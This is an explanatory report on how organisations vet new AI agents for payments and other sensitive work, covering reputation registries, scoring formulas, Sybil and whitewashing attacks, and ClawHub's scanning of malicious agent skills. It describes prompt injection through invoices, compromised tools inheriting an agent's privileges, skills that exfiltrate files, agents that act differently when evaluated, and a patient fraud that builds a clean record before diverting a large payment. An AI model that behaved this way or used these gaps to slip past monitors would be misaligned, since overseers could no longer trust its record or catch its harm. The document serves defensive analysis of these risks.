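# Human Review and Automated Scoring in Admitting New AI Agents to High-Stakes Work

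## What has to be decided when an AI agent has no track record

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in other systems as well as producing text. It might send messages, buy goods, prescribe medicines or run code. Admission is the decision whether an organisation will let an agent handle money, patients, credentials or government data, and with what limits. The organisation can base this decision on automated scoring, human review or both. Automated scoring is any verdict or number that a machine produces for this purpose. In human review, a person examines the agent, its components or its decisions and has the power to refuse or stop it. Choosing between these methods is hardest when the agent is new, because nobody can yet look up how it did the same work elsewhere.

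A supplier may offer a firm an agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays them, which requires access to the firm's payments system. The supplier can describe and demonstrate the agent, but has no earlier customers. Banks face much the same problem with agents that their customers bring. In November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, said that a bank does not know whether such an agent has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. By then, some large American banks had begun to turn outside agents away. Citi does not let them log in to customer accounts or make transactions, though it allows limited read-only access through certain approved providers, IBTimes UK reported in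 *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The reports behind that article did not establish widespread losses, so the banks were acting mostly on uncertainty about the agents.

### What a track record would show

A track record is verified evidence of how an agent behaved in earlier use, tied to an identity that it cannot easily replace. The invoice agent's track record would show how often it paid the wrong amount, what it did with a forged invoice and whether anyone had to switch it off. The amount of evidence also matters, because a perfect score from four customers is weaker evidence than the same score from four thousand. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of markets where software agents sell services, separates the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning how much observed history supports it.

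The history also has to be in the relevant kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a proposed design for agent marketplaces, gives a hypothetical example of two agents bidding to audit the security of a financial contract that holds $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, plus ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. The other has completed far fewer tasks, but 30 of them are security audits that human experts verified, with 85% success. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. The firm with the payments system can make the same mistake if it accepts an excellent record in drafting emails as evidence that an agent can pay invoices.

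A record also gives whoever controls the agent something to lose. In Gatta and colleagues' model, the controller can cheat at any point by taking a share of the value passing through the agent, then start again from a worse position. Cheating is profitable when the amount taken plus the value of starting again, minus the cost of starting again, exceeds the value of staying honest. Customers in the model entrust more to an agent as its reputation grows, so the controller of a new agent has little to lose by cheating but can't steal much. A firm that gives an unknown agent full payment access on its first day removes that protection.

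There may be other grounds for trusting an agent that has no track record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes trust by provenance, where the organisation knows the agent directly, from trust by mediation, where a shared agreement binds the parties behind the agents. Neither is available in open environments, and the paper holds that the only remaining ground, inference from behaviour, is easily manipulated. The missing record is an inconvenience if the firm's own engineers built the invoice agent, but a much bigger problem if the agent comes from a stranger on the internet.

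### Incompetent, vulnerable and malicious agents

An agent can be bad at its job without anyone intending harm. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a money-laundering screening agent at a Vietnamese commercial bank that ran in shadow mode, alongside the real process but without deciding anything. The agent handled 27 customer cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. A simulation test eventually flagged the problem. Tests on realistic cases with known answers can find such faults, provided they include awkward cases.

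A competent agent may still be vulnerable to attackers. One method is prompt injection, text written to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. An invoice could include such text in its small print. Attackers can also exploit the agent's tools. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because the payments were made through a trusted agent. Accuracy tests would not have exposed this weakness. A firm can find it by using a red team, people who attack a system to discover where it breaks, and can limit the damage by giving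 the agent fewer permissions.

A malicious agent is built to do harm, but it may do its assigned job well until it causes that harm. Harm can also come from a component such as an agent skill, an installable package of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability and runs with the agent's permissions. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) describes a finance team that installs a skill to reconcile invoices. Everything seems fine for a week, and then a supplier calls about a confidential attachment that the automation has forwarded. A reviewer assessing a skill needs to know who published it, what its code does and whether it has changed since installation.

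Behavioural tests are weakest against this last danger because the maker can design the agent to pass them. The cyber agencies add that some agents behave differently when evaluated, even when nobody designed them to. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, sorts risks by source: user inputs, the environment the agent observes, outside tools and the agent's own decision-making. By this classification, three of the four sources lie outside the agent, and a firm that inspects only the agent's central model will miss them.

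### Kinds of automated scoring

The simplest automated check is a rule-based detector, which flags material that matches patterns written in advance. Malware signatures, the recorded fingerprints of known harmful files, work this way. Rules can also govern actions. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) defines a function that returns a decision on each request based on the agent's declared permissions, its autonomy level from 0 to 4, its limits on amounts and request rates, and its count of recent refusals. A new agent has no recent refusals, so at first such a function relies almost entirely on what someone has declared about the agent.

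Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless material instead of following written patterns. They can recognise variants that no rule anticipated, but what they recognise depends on the examples. A language-model judge reads an agent's instructions, code or logged actions and returns a verdict. It can respond to meaning as well as wording, but an attacker may have written the text it reads, so it too is exposed to prompt injection.

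A sandbox run puts the agent in an isolated environment and records what it does. This provides evidence of how the agent behaves, which reading the code may not, but only in situations the testers thought to set up. Reputation formulas calculate a score from ratings, completed tasks and similar history, which a new agent lacks. Chishti and colleagues list possible remedies, including requiring a larger financial stake that the agent forfeits for bad work, restricting it to sandboxed tasks, and using demonstration tasks to start a record. They say the right balance still needs empirical study.

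The paper's design also ranks evidence by how hard it is to fool, with static analysis of code at the bottom, automated tests above it and adversarial review by experts at the top. The paper assumes this order, which many people in security would accept, and lists how to measure the strength of evidence as an open problem. Much of what has to be settled here is whether expert review belongs at the top.

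### Where a person can act

A person can examine the agent before admission, approve its actions one at a time, or check a sample of its work afterwards. Under the deployment checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an organisation sorts the agent's decisions into those that need human review before execution, those that need it afterwards, and those the agent makes alone.

Review before admission happens once, so it can be thorough, but it goes out of date. In the cyber agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation evaluated permissions only at initial deployment, and the compromise came later. Having a person approve each action avoids that problem but takes a lot of reviewers' time. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October 2026 that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according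 to IBTimes UK. Escalation takes less time because the automated check, or the agent itself, passes only some cases to a person. Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards takes even less and can reveal a recurring fault, but it happens too late to stop the payments under review.

Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. The difference depends on how well wrong answers can be told apart from right ones and sent to a reviewer. The study covers honest errors, whereas an agent built to deceive has no reason to mark its harmful actions as doubtful.

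An organisation can also use staged admission, reducing human review in phases as the agent meets agreed conditions. The invoice agent might begin by preparing payments for a clerk to release, which takes the clerk's time but builds a track record. It might then release small payments to known suppliers itself.

### What counts as novel, and for whom

An attack is novel to a detector if the detector's rules, signatures or training data do not represent that kind of attack. Even a ten-year-old trick is novel to a scanner until its developers add it. Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting computer break-ins, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, already described attacks as "novel" to the detection system.

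*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a detector for agents, gives some idea of the gaps in automated detection. Its risk categories cover 8 of the 17 agent threats listed by OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used security guidance. The detector may still catch attacks outside its categories, and it may miss attacks within them. An attack that is new to the detector may also be familiar to a reviewer from another job, and the reverse can also happen. Finding out whether people catch what machines miss therefore requires testing both on the same attacks.

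The first arguments for automated scoring are volume and speed. Axelsson estimated that even a small installation with a few dozen users could generate a million log records a day, more than any staff could read. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial companies published a framework that places a checkpoint between every agent decision and its execution, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains. According to FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* (2026), the reason is that agents work too fast for hands-on human oversight to be practical. A fixed rule also treats the last applicant of the day the same as the first. Expert reviewers may disagree with one another, as Chishti and colleagues point out, and they make errors even on work they know well.

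The argument for human review is that an action's harm often lies in its purpose rather than its form. The cyber agencies imagine an insider who tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete files, so the request would pass a permissions check. Someone who knows what firewall logs are for would ask why a patch requires deleting them. The example is persuasive but invented, and Bouzoukas's invoice story weakens the case for human review. In that story, a malicious skill requests broad access to email and files, which looks reasonable in context, and a human reviewer might well have approved it.

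### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Three quantities describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of harmful items among everything submitted, which depends on the applicants and doesn't change when the check improves.

Suppose that 10,000 agents apply for admission and 1% of them are malicious. The detector has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate.

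| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 90 attackers, misses 10 and raises 198 false alarms, so 31% of its 288 flags are correct. A firm that rejected every flagged applicant would turn away more than two honest agents for each malicious one. If only one applicant in a thousand were malicious, about 4% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

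The result surprises people because they focus on the 2% and forget how many harmless applicants it applies to, which is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title. In his example, with two break-ins a day among a million log records, a detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. He expected staff to ignore a system whose alarms were false much more often than that, though his evidence came from power stations, mills and ships because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

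One response is to have people review the agents the detector flags. Reviewing 288 agents is manageable, while reviewing 10,000 may not be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, argues for accepting more false alarms and having analysts sift them, because tightening the detector risks missing real attacks. If a looser setting raised recall to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 5%, it would catch five more attackers and add 297 false alarms, or about 60 extra reviews for each extra attacker. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on what an attacker with payment access could take. How to divide cases between a score and a few reviewers is a separate problem.

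Reviewing flagged agents won't catch the ten attackers that passed. Suppose all ten used the same novel method. The detector's recall against that method is then zero, whatever its average recall, and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases will never see the method. Someone would have to check the 9,712 agents that passed, of which about one in 970 is malicious. A random sample of 500 would have roughly a 41% chance of including at least one of the ten, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as malicious.

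Seven cases offer evidence on how such checks work in practice. Reputation registries, coding agents and Utah's AI prescribing pilots involve agents directly, while skill marketplaces and the studies of malicious skills involve components that agents run. FedRAMP 20x (a US government route for approving cloud services) and bank account opening are comparable admission systems whose applicants are not agents.

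## Reputation registries: the score of an agent nobody has used

A firm that can't find a track record for an invoice agent may still find a reputation score. Developers enter their agents in public lists called agent registries so that customers or other agents can find them, and some registries publish a score for each agent. Nobody vets the entries in an open registry. The registry still has to show something beside the name of an agent that nobody has used, and that choice affects how easily a dishonest operator can start again with a new entry.

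### How three systems compute a score

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. The standard has one list for identities, one for client feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The last is the closest to expert review. The first agents registered on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the registries on three blockchains, found that the list of independent checks was still not in use by mid-May.

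A client rates an agent by submitting a number, with an optional label for what it measures. Anyone who wants a score asks the registry for the average, choosing which reviewers and labels to include. A new agent has no ratings and therefore no average. Only about a fifth of the 173,473 agents that Xiong and colleagues counted had any rating. Many entries were placeholders. The share with both a valid registration file and a declared service was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. The ratings are also hard to compare, because clients enter marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue in the same field.

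The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and has no official standing. It defines a score from 0 to 1 but gives no formula. Competing providers would compute the score by their own methods, as credit bureaus do for people. A new agent should receive between 0.40 and 0.60, which Hood calls neutral. A customer who sees 0.50 can't tell whether the agent has no history or a mixed one unless the provider also publishes the score's components, which the draft recommends but doesn't require. The draft also recommends that a score used to authorise a purchase be no more than 30 seconds old, but recalculating a newcomer's score that often adds no evidence about the agent.

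Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, another Internet-Draft, gives a complete formula. It counts an agent's browser tasks and its sales over the previous 90 days. With success rates $r_b$ and $r_s$ and counts $n_b$ and $n_s$, the score is, apart from rounding,

$$400\, r_b \min\left(1, \frac{n_b}{100}\right) + 600\, r_s \min\left(1, \frac{n_s}{50}\right).$$

An agent that succeeds in 95% of 80 tasks and 95% of 40 sales scores about 760 out of 1,000, while a newcomer scores 0. The score also determines how much of a customer's payment the marketplace holds back until the agent delivers: all of it at a score of 0, 44% at 700, and never less than 25%.

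The formula rewards volume so that one lucky job can't produce a high score, but it mixes quantity with quality. An agent with a perfect record on 70 tasks and 35 sales scores 700, the same as an agent that fails three times in ten over 100 tasks and 50 sales. That difference in reliability would matter a great deal to the firm with invoices to pay.

### When missing history becomes a number

By its own account, one scoring service entered a default value of 2.5 wherever it had no data, and 98% of its entries were such estimates. The service reported that 84.6% of its 974,000 agents scored between 2.0 and 2.9 as a result, and none scored above 4.0. It had also added small offsets derived from each agent's identification number to spread the scores out, so two agents could score 2.3 and 2.7 only because their identification numbers differed.

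The service then announced a new formula that leaves out missing items, gives their weight to the items with data, and labels agents without any data as such. The label is more useful to a customer than an invented score. The reweighting is riskier, since an agent with data on only one item would get its whole score from that item. One of the three general signals the service kept was the length of the agent's description, which the owner can increase at will.

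Chishti and colleagues designed *AgentReputation* to improve record-keeping in agent marketplaces. They give three reasons why existing reputation systems fail for agents. An agent can learn to satisfy the evaluation without being good at the job. Skill at one kind of work doesn't reliably carry over to another. Existing systems also treat all the checks behind a record as equally informative, though these range from light automated tests to costly expert review.

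Chishti and colleagues' design stores an entry for every verified task, giving the type of check, its outcome, its strength, its date and any later dispute. Each kind of work has its own "reputation card", on which stronger and more recent checks count for more. A new agent's cards are all blank. When there is little strong evidence, the customer can refuse the agent or demand a larger deposit. Chishti and colleagues also suggest generating fresh test tasks, so that agents can't prepare for known ones, and assigning checkers at random to make collusion harder. They did not build or test the design.

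### How long a clean record has to be

The Beta model is a standard way to turn a record into a probability. In this model, each transaction goes well with the same probability $p$, the agent's reliability, regardless of how the others went. Before any evidence, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After $s$ good transactions and $f$ bad ones, the updated belief about $p$ is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$, and its average is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. A new agent therefore gets an average of 0.5, the midpoint of Hood's neutral band, but its reliability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

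A cautious firm would use a lower bound instead, the value $L$ that $p$ exceeds with 95% probability. After $n$ good transactions and no bad ones, the probability that $p$ lies below $L$ is $L^{n+1}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$L = 0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

For $L$ to reach 0.99, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 - 1$, or about 297.07, so the agent needs 298 clean transactions in a row.

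| Clean transactions in a row | Average estimate of reliability | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 54.9% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| 297 | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 2,994 | 99.97% | 99.9% |

One bad transaction raises the number of good ones needed to support a 99% lower bound on an agent's success rate from 298 to 471. Few registered agents come close to either number. Rated agents on Base had 4.3 ratings each on average, and four perfect ratings support a lower bound of only 55%. SwarmScore stops giving extra credit for volume after 50 sales, when nearly 6% of an agent's sales could still be going wrong. Even 99% is a modest standard for paying invoices, since a firm with 1,000 invoices a month would expect ten errors a month at that rate.

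### An agent that behaves well until trusted

The calculation assumes that $p$ is the same for every transaction, but a dishonest operator can make $p$ depend on the amount. Its agent pays 297 small invoices correctly and diverts the payment for the first large one. Until then, its record is identical to that of an honest agent with 297 clean transactions, so any formula that uses only the record gives both agents the same score.

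A flawless record can even favour the fraud. An honest agent with 99% reliability has only a 5% chance of completing 297 transactions without an error, while a fraud that makes no mistakes on small jobs succeeds every time. Suppose that 1% of applicants are patient frauds of this kind and the rest are honest and 99% reliable. About 17% of those that reach 297 clean transactions are then frauds. If the honest agents are 99.9% reliable, the share is about 1.3%. The trial period removes incompetent agents and impatient frauds, but it doesn't reduce the proportion of patient ones. Giving large transactions more weight makes the fraud harder to prepare, since the operator must first handle larger sums honestly, but the operator can still wait for an even larger transaction to steal from.

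Customers, including those that are AI agents, may also check an agent's work less as its record grows. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put six language models in a survival game where checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. When the teammate was always right, four of the six checked roughly 60–85% less than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3.

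When the teammate failed twice after three reliable games, Opus averaged 2.5 checks, about half its rate with no history, although that average includes games before the failures. Checking less made sense in this game, and models that formed trust earned more. The teammate failed on a fixed schedule and wasn't trying to exploit anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how much a deceiver could take. The result suggests that an operator who waits before exploiting a customer will often find that customer less watchful.

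### Many identities and new identities

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. An operator might open a hundred accounts and use them to praise its own agent or disparage a competitor's. An intermediate revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard required an agent to authorise each reviewer and restricted scores to between 0 and 100, and acknowledged that Sybil attacks would remain possible. The deployed version has neither restriction. It prevents an agent's registered owner or operator from rating the agent, but the owner can open another account and rate it from there.

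Xiong and colleagues worked out what manipulation costs. Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$ on a 100-point scale, and the attacker wants to raise the average to $t$. The number of perfect ratings needed is

$$k = n\,\frac{t-m}{100-t},$$

rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 70 needs 20 perfect ones to reach 90. The median agent needed just one, at a cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Since the deployed contract allows enormous positive and negative values, sabotage is just as cheap. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero.

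To look for manipulation, the researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds and grouped accounts with a common source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source is circumstantial evidence, because strangers can receive their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups also repeated the same scores and labels across many agents. Without ratings from flagged reviewers, only about 6,000 of the 173,473 registered agents have any rating.

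On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received only 70 cents, and the study didn't establish that anyone had lost money because of a false score. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or task, and Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence. That would make attacks more expensive, but an operator can pay its own agent from another account and lose only the fees. Stone lists this trick among the known attacks on SwarmScore.

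Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. An operator gains from this whenever a newcomer is better off than a known cheat. Under AGTP-TRUST, an operator whose agent has fallen to 0.30 can register another and start at about 0.50. SwarmScore removes that gain by starting newcomers at 0, which puts every honest newcomer level with the worst known agents. Its 90-day window also lets an operator shed a bad record by waiting three months. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens that keep their ratings when sold, so a dishonest operator can buy one with a good record.

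### Why newcomers have to bear a cost

Whitewashing is much older than AI agents. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who told invented stories in an online support group for people with eating disorders. When the members found her out, she moved to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. People who hear of such cases become suspicious of newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

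Friedman and Resnick modelled the problem as a repeated game in which players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Some players leave after every round and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but changing names is free.

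If names were permanent, players could trust newcomers and punish only those who had cheated. But when players can freely change names, a cheat can take the 2 points and return as a trusted newcomer, so this rule fails. Alternatively, everybody could stop cooperating after a single act of cheating. This works in theory, but one malicious player or one accidental wrong move would end cooperation for the whole community.

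In the arrangement that survives, newcomers cooperate while established players take advantage of them, and afterwards they become established themselves. With the payoffs above, a player gains 1 extra point by cheating a cooperative partner. If the player then returns under a new name and meets an established player, they lose a point instead of gaining one, which leaves them 2 points worse off. Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free and there is a small chance of mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large population produces substantially more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers lose points too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

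They considered two ways around the problem. One is an entry fee, which lets established players trust newcomers at once but shuts out people who would gain little from joining. The other is a certificate that gives each person one irreplaceable pseudonym per community without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the certificate would have to attach to the person or company in control, because an operator can copy an agent in seconds.

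The argument applies to agent registries, except that cheating there can be far more profitable. Players in the game can gain only a point by cheating, so modest dues deter them, but an agent with access to a payments system may be able to steal millions in one transaction. Its operator will treat the dues as a business expense unless they exceed what one betrayal can earn or something else limits the theft.

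### Deposits, restricted access, vouching and human review

A deposit like the one Chishti and colleagues propose makes the operator pay in advance for possible harm. To deter theft, it must be about as large as what the agent could steal. An invoice agent that can release $200,000 before anyone checks would need a deposit of about that much, which many honest small developers couldn't afford. Somebody must also decide when the operator has forfeited the deposit. SwarmScore holds back a newcomer's full payment instead, which is cheaper but protects only the fee for the job, not the money in an account the agent can reach.

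Restricting a new agent's access directly limits the harm it can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes capping transaction values and requiring oversight for agents with little trust, then loosening these restrictions as their reputation improves. Hood limits agents without a verified identity to simple queries unless they obtain a further certificate. These restrictions cause honest newcomers to lose business and grow more slowly, and customers have to supervise them, as when physicians in Utah review the first prescriptions by an AI system. Caps on individual agents are also weak against Sybil attacks, in which one operator creates many identities. A hundred identities with a $500 limit each can take $50,000, so the cap has to cover everything one operator controls, and the organisation has to know who the operator is.

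Vouching can limit how much a buyer risks without identifying every operator. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment-authorisation system in which agents extend limited capacity to one another. An attacker can't increase the capacity that honest agents extend to its part of the network by creating more identities there. A high score in a public registry sets no such limit, so a buyer that relies on it may risk any amount. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes signed credentials for particular skills, issued by other agents or a reputable consortium. The party that vouches takes on some of the risk, which gives it a reason to look carefully, but a patient fraud can still deceive it, and vouching favours developers with connections.

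People have a small role in these scoring proposals. Hood mentions sending agents below a chosen score to human review, but only as an illustration. If the threshold were above 0.60, every newcomer would go to a reviewer. *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026) describes a later design that adds safety tests. Software sends an agent harmful requests and grades its replies with fixed patterns or, where those are inconclusive, with several language models. A human expert examines a test result only if the operator appeals, and people must also review a case before any public penalty. Reviewers can therefore correct a false accusation, but they never see an agent that wrongly passes. Stone acknowledges that the score doesn't measure novel attacks outside the test library.

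The tests also start only after an operator's agents have together made 25 sales or completed 50 browser tasks within 90 days, or handled a single transaction of at least $5,000. Until then, an agent is labeled "Not Yet Evaluated", and the formula infers up to 70 of the 100 safety points from how reliably the agent delivers, which a patient fraudster also does well. Stone assumes that agents with higher safety scores cause fewer incidents and plans to check this after launch.

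For finance, healthcare and government, Stone describes a stricter version that starts testing in the first session, has people do half the assessment, and costs three to five times as much as the standard design. The basis for that estimate is weak. The March version of Stone's *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (2026) estimated that the standard design costs about $5.22 per agent a month, but it also assumed 60 tests a day at one to two cents each. If each agent takes that many, the monthly cost is $18 to $36. The September revision dropped these cost estimates. It still charges operators $50 for an additional appeal to a human expert, and if a review costs about that much, having people assess five tests would cost about $250.

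Unlike a deposit, human review tells the organisation something about the agent and its operator, but the organisation usually pays for it. Ethereum's registry took in more than 13,000 agents on launch day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have taken 6,500 hours, or more than three years of one person's working time. An attacker who can register for a few cents could fill the queue with worthless applications. Charging applicants for the review would discourage this but would also exclude some honest ones. The alternative is a cheap automated filter before human review, like the one skill marketplaces use to scan the components they list.

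## Skill marketplaces: automated scanning before listing, and what passed it

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and accounts. Its official marketplace for skills, ClawHub, opened in January 2026 and at first let almost anyone publish without a security check. By June, ClawHub was running every new version of a skill through several scanners before listing it. Attackers kept publishing, and outside researchers kept looking for what the scanners had missed, so ClawHub provides unusually good evidence of how an automated filter performs under real attack.

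A skill is only one component of an agent, so this evidence applies only partly to whole agents. A malicious skill can do as much damage as a malicious agent, but a reviewer can read all of its files. An agent also contains a model, whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading files, and a buyer may never see the instructions of an agent that runs on its supplier's servers. If reading a skill isn't enough to find the harm in it, reading what a supplier discloses about an agent probably won't be enough either. Success with skills would be weaker evidence about agents than failure is, because agents are harder to inspect.

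### Open publishing and the first campaign

In ClawHub's first weeks, anyone could publish a skill if they had an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. Four days later, seven attackers published 386 malicious skills, 354 from a single account.

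Koi Security (2026), a firm that sells protection against malicious software packages, disclosed the campaign on February 1 and named it ClawHavoc. One of its researchers had used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and validated every finding himself. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters, and their documentation told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was malware. On Macs, the malware stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

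In Koi's audit, an agent flagged suspicious skills and a researcher checked them. ClawHub had no scanner yet, so the audit can't show whether people catch what scanners miss. Koi also didn't report how many of the flagged skills the researcher rejected.

The audit shows that a count of malicious skills reveals little about the variety of attacks. Koi sorted the six skills outside the main campaign into three further groups, so the 341 skills represented only four kinds of attack. A detector that recognised only the main campaign would have had a recall of 98% but missed three of the four kinds.

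Three different totals for the malicious skills circulate, and they look like a rising series until one checks the dates.

| Counter | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | February 1 | The 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | February 5 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |
| Koi Security | February 16 | More than 10,700 skills scanned as ClawHub grew | 824 |

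The largest count, 1,184, is older than the count of 824. Antiy CERT reached it by searching the repository's history, including packages that ClawHub had already taken down. It attributed the 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which had published 1,067 of them. Koi's two counts are more comparable with each other. Between them, the number of known malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, while their share of the marketplace fell from 12% to under 8%.

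Other researchers found very different shares. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks, whereas *ClawdPwned*, a scholarly audit of 2,556 skills, classified only 49, or 1.9%, as likely malicious. TechInformed reported that Snyk, another security firm, had found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills, but such flaws can result from carelessness as easily as from malice. The researchers examined the marketplace at different times and used different definitions of careless, risky and malicious skills.

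The disagreement affects how much to trust a flag. For the detector in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 86% of flags would be correct if 12% of skills were malicious, but fewer than half would be correct if only 1.9% were malicious.

ClawHub's first response was to remove the malicious skills by hand. A security notice said by February 3 that this had been done, but two days later Antiy CERT could still reach 60 packages from one of the accounts, with 14,285 downloads between them. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a way for users to report skills. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 reports open at once, and the marketplace automatically hid any skill that at least three users had reported. The rule lets users act before staff do, but anyone who controls three accounts can hide a competitor's legitimate skill, much as the owners of false accounts can sabotage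 ratings in an agent registry.

### From malware checks to a model as judge

In early February, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packed each published skill into an archive and calculated a fingerprint of its contents. If VirusTotal had already analysed an archive with the same fingerprint, it returned the existing verdict. Otherwise ClawHub uploaded the archive, and a language model read the instructions and scripts and summarised what they would do.

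ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones but kept them available, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily. At this stage, however, the first scan ran after publication, so a new skill could be public before any check.

OpenClaw acknowledged the limits of this approach in the same announcement. A virus signature can't match a harmful instruction written in ordinary language, and a bundled script that sends a user's logs to a stranger may contain no known malware. OpenClaw therefore added its own scanner, later called ClawScan. The first version was OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, with instructions to look for the agent-specific risks on OWASP's lists.

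On June 1, OpenClaw announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA and moved the main check ahead of listing. When a publisher submitted a new version, three scanners examined it:

- static analysis, which searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it
- VirusTotal, for known malware
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour

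ClawScan, a language-model judge, then assessed their results alongside the skill's origin, description and any earlier moderation. It returned a verdict of Clean, Suspicious or Malicious and a "Skill Card" listing the skill's publisher and capabilities. SkillSpector's findings were advisory and could not block a skill on their own.

OpenClaw's published results for 67,453 skill versions are a warning against relying on a single scanner to admit agents. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the versions, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%, but the scanners seldom flagged the same ones. For example, VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 versions, or 9.4% of those flagged by either. If each had flagged the same number of versions at random, the overlap would still have been about 2,545.

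OpenClaw says the scanners' results differ because they look for different dangers. This is plausible, since a skill can have broad permissions without containing malware. But the data can't show which scanner was right, because measuring a scanner's accuracy requires labels that don't depend on that scanner. Of the 206 versions that ClawScan classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. ClawScan received both scanners' results before it classified the versions, so those numbers may reflect how much weight it gives each scanner.

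In the same data, at least one of the three scanners flagged about 35,600 versions, more than half the total, so a marketplace can't simply send every flagged skill to a person. Even if the flagged versions included all 206 that ClawScan considered malicious, a reviewer would have to open about 170 versions to find each of those. The judge is useful mainly because it shortens that list, but it can also mistakenly clear a version that a scanner correctly flagged.

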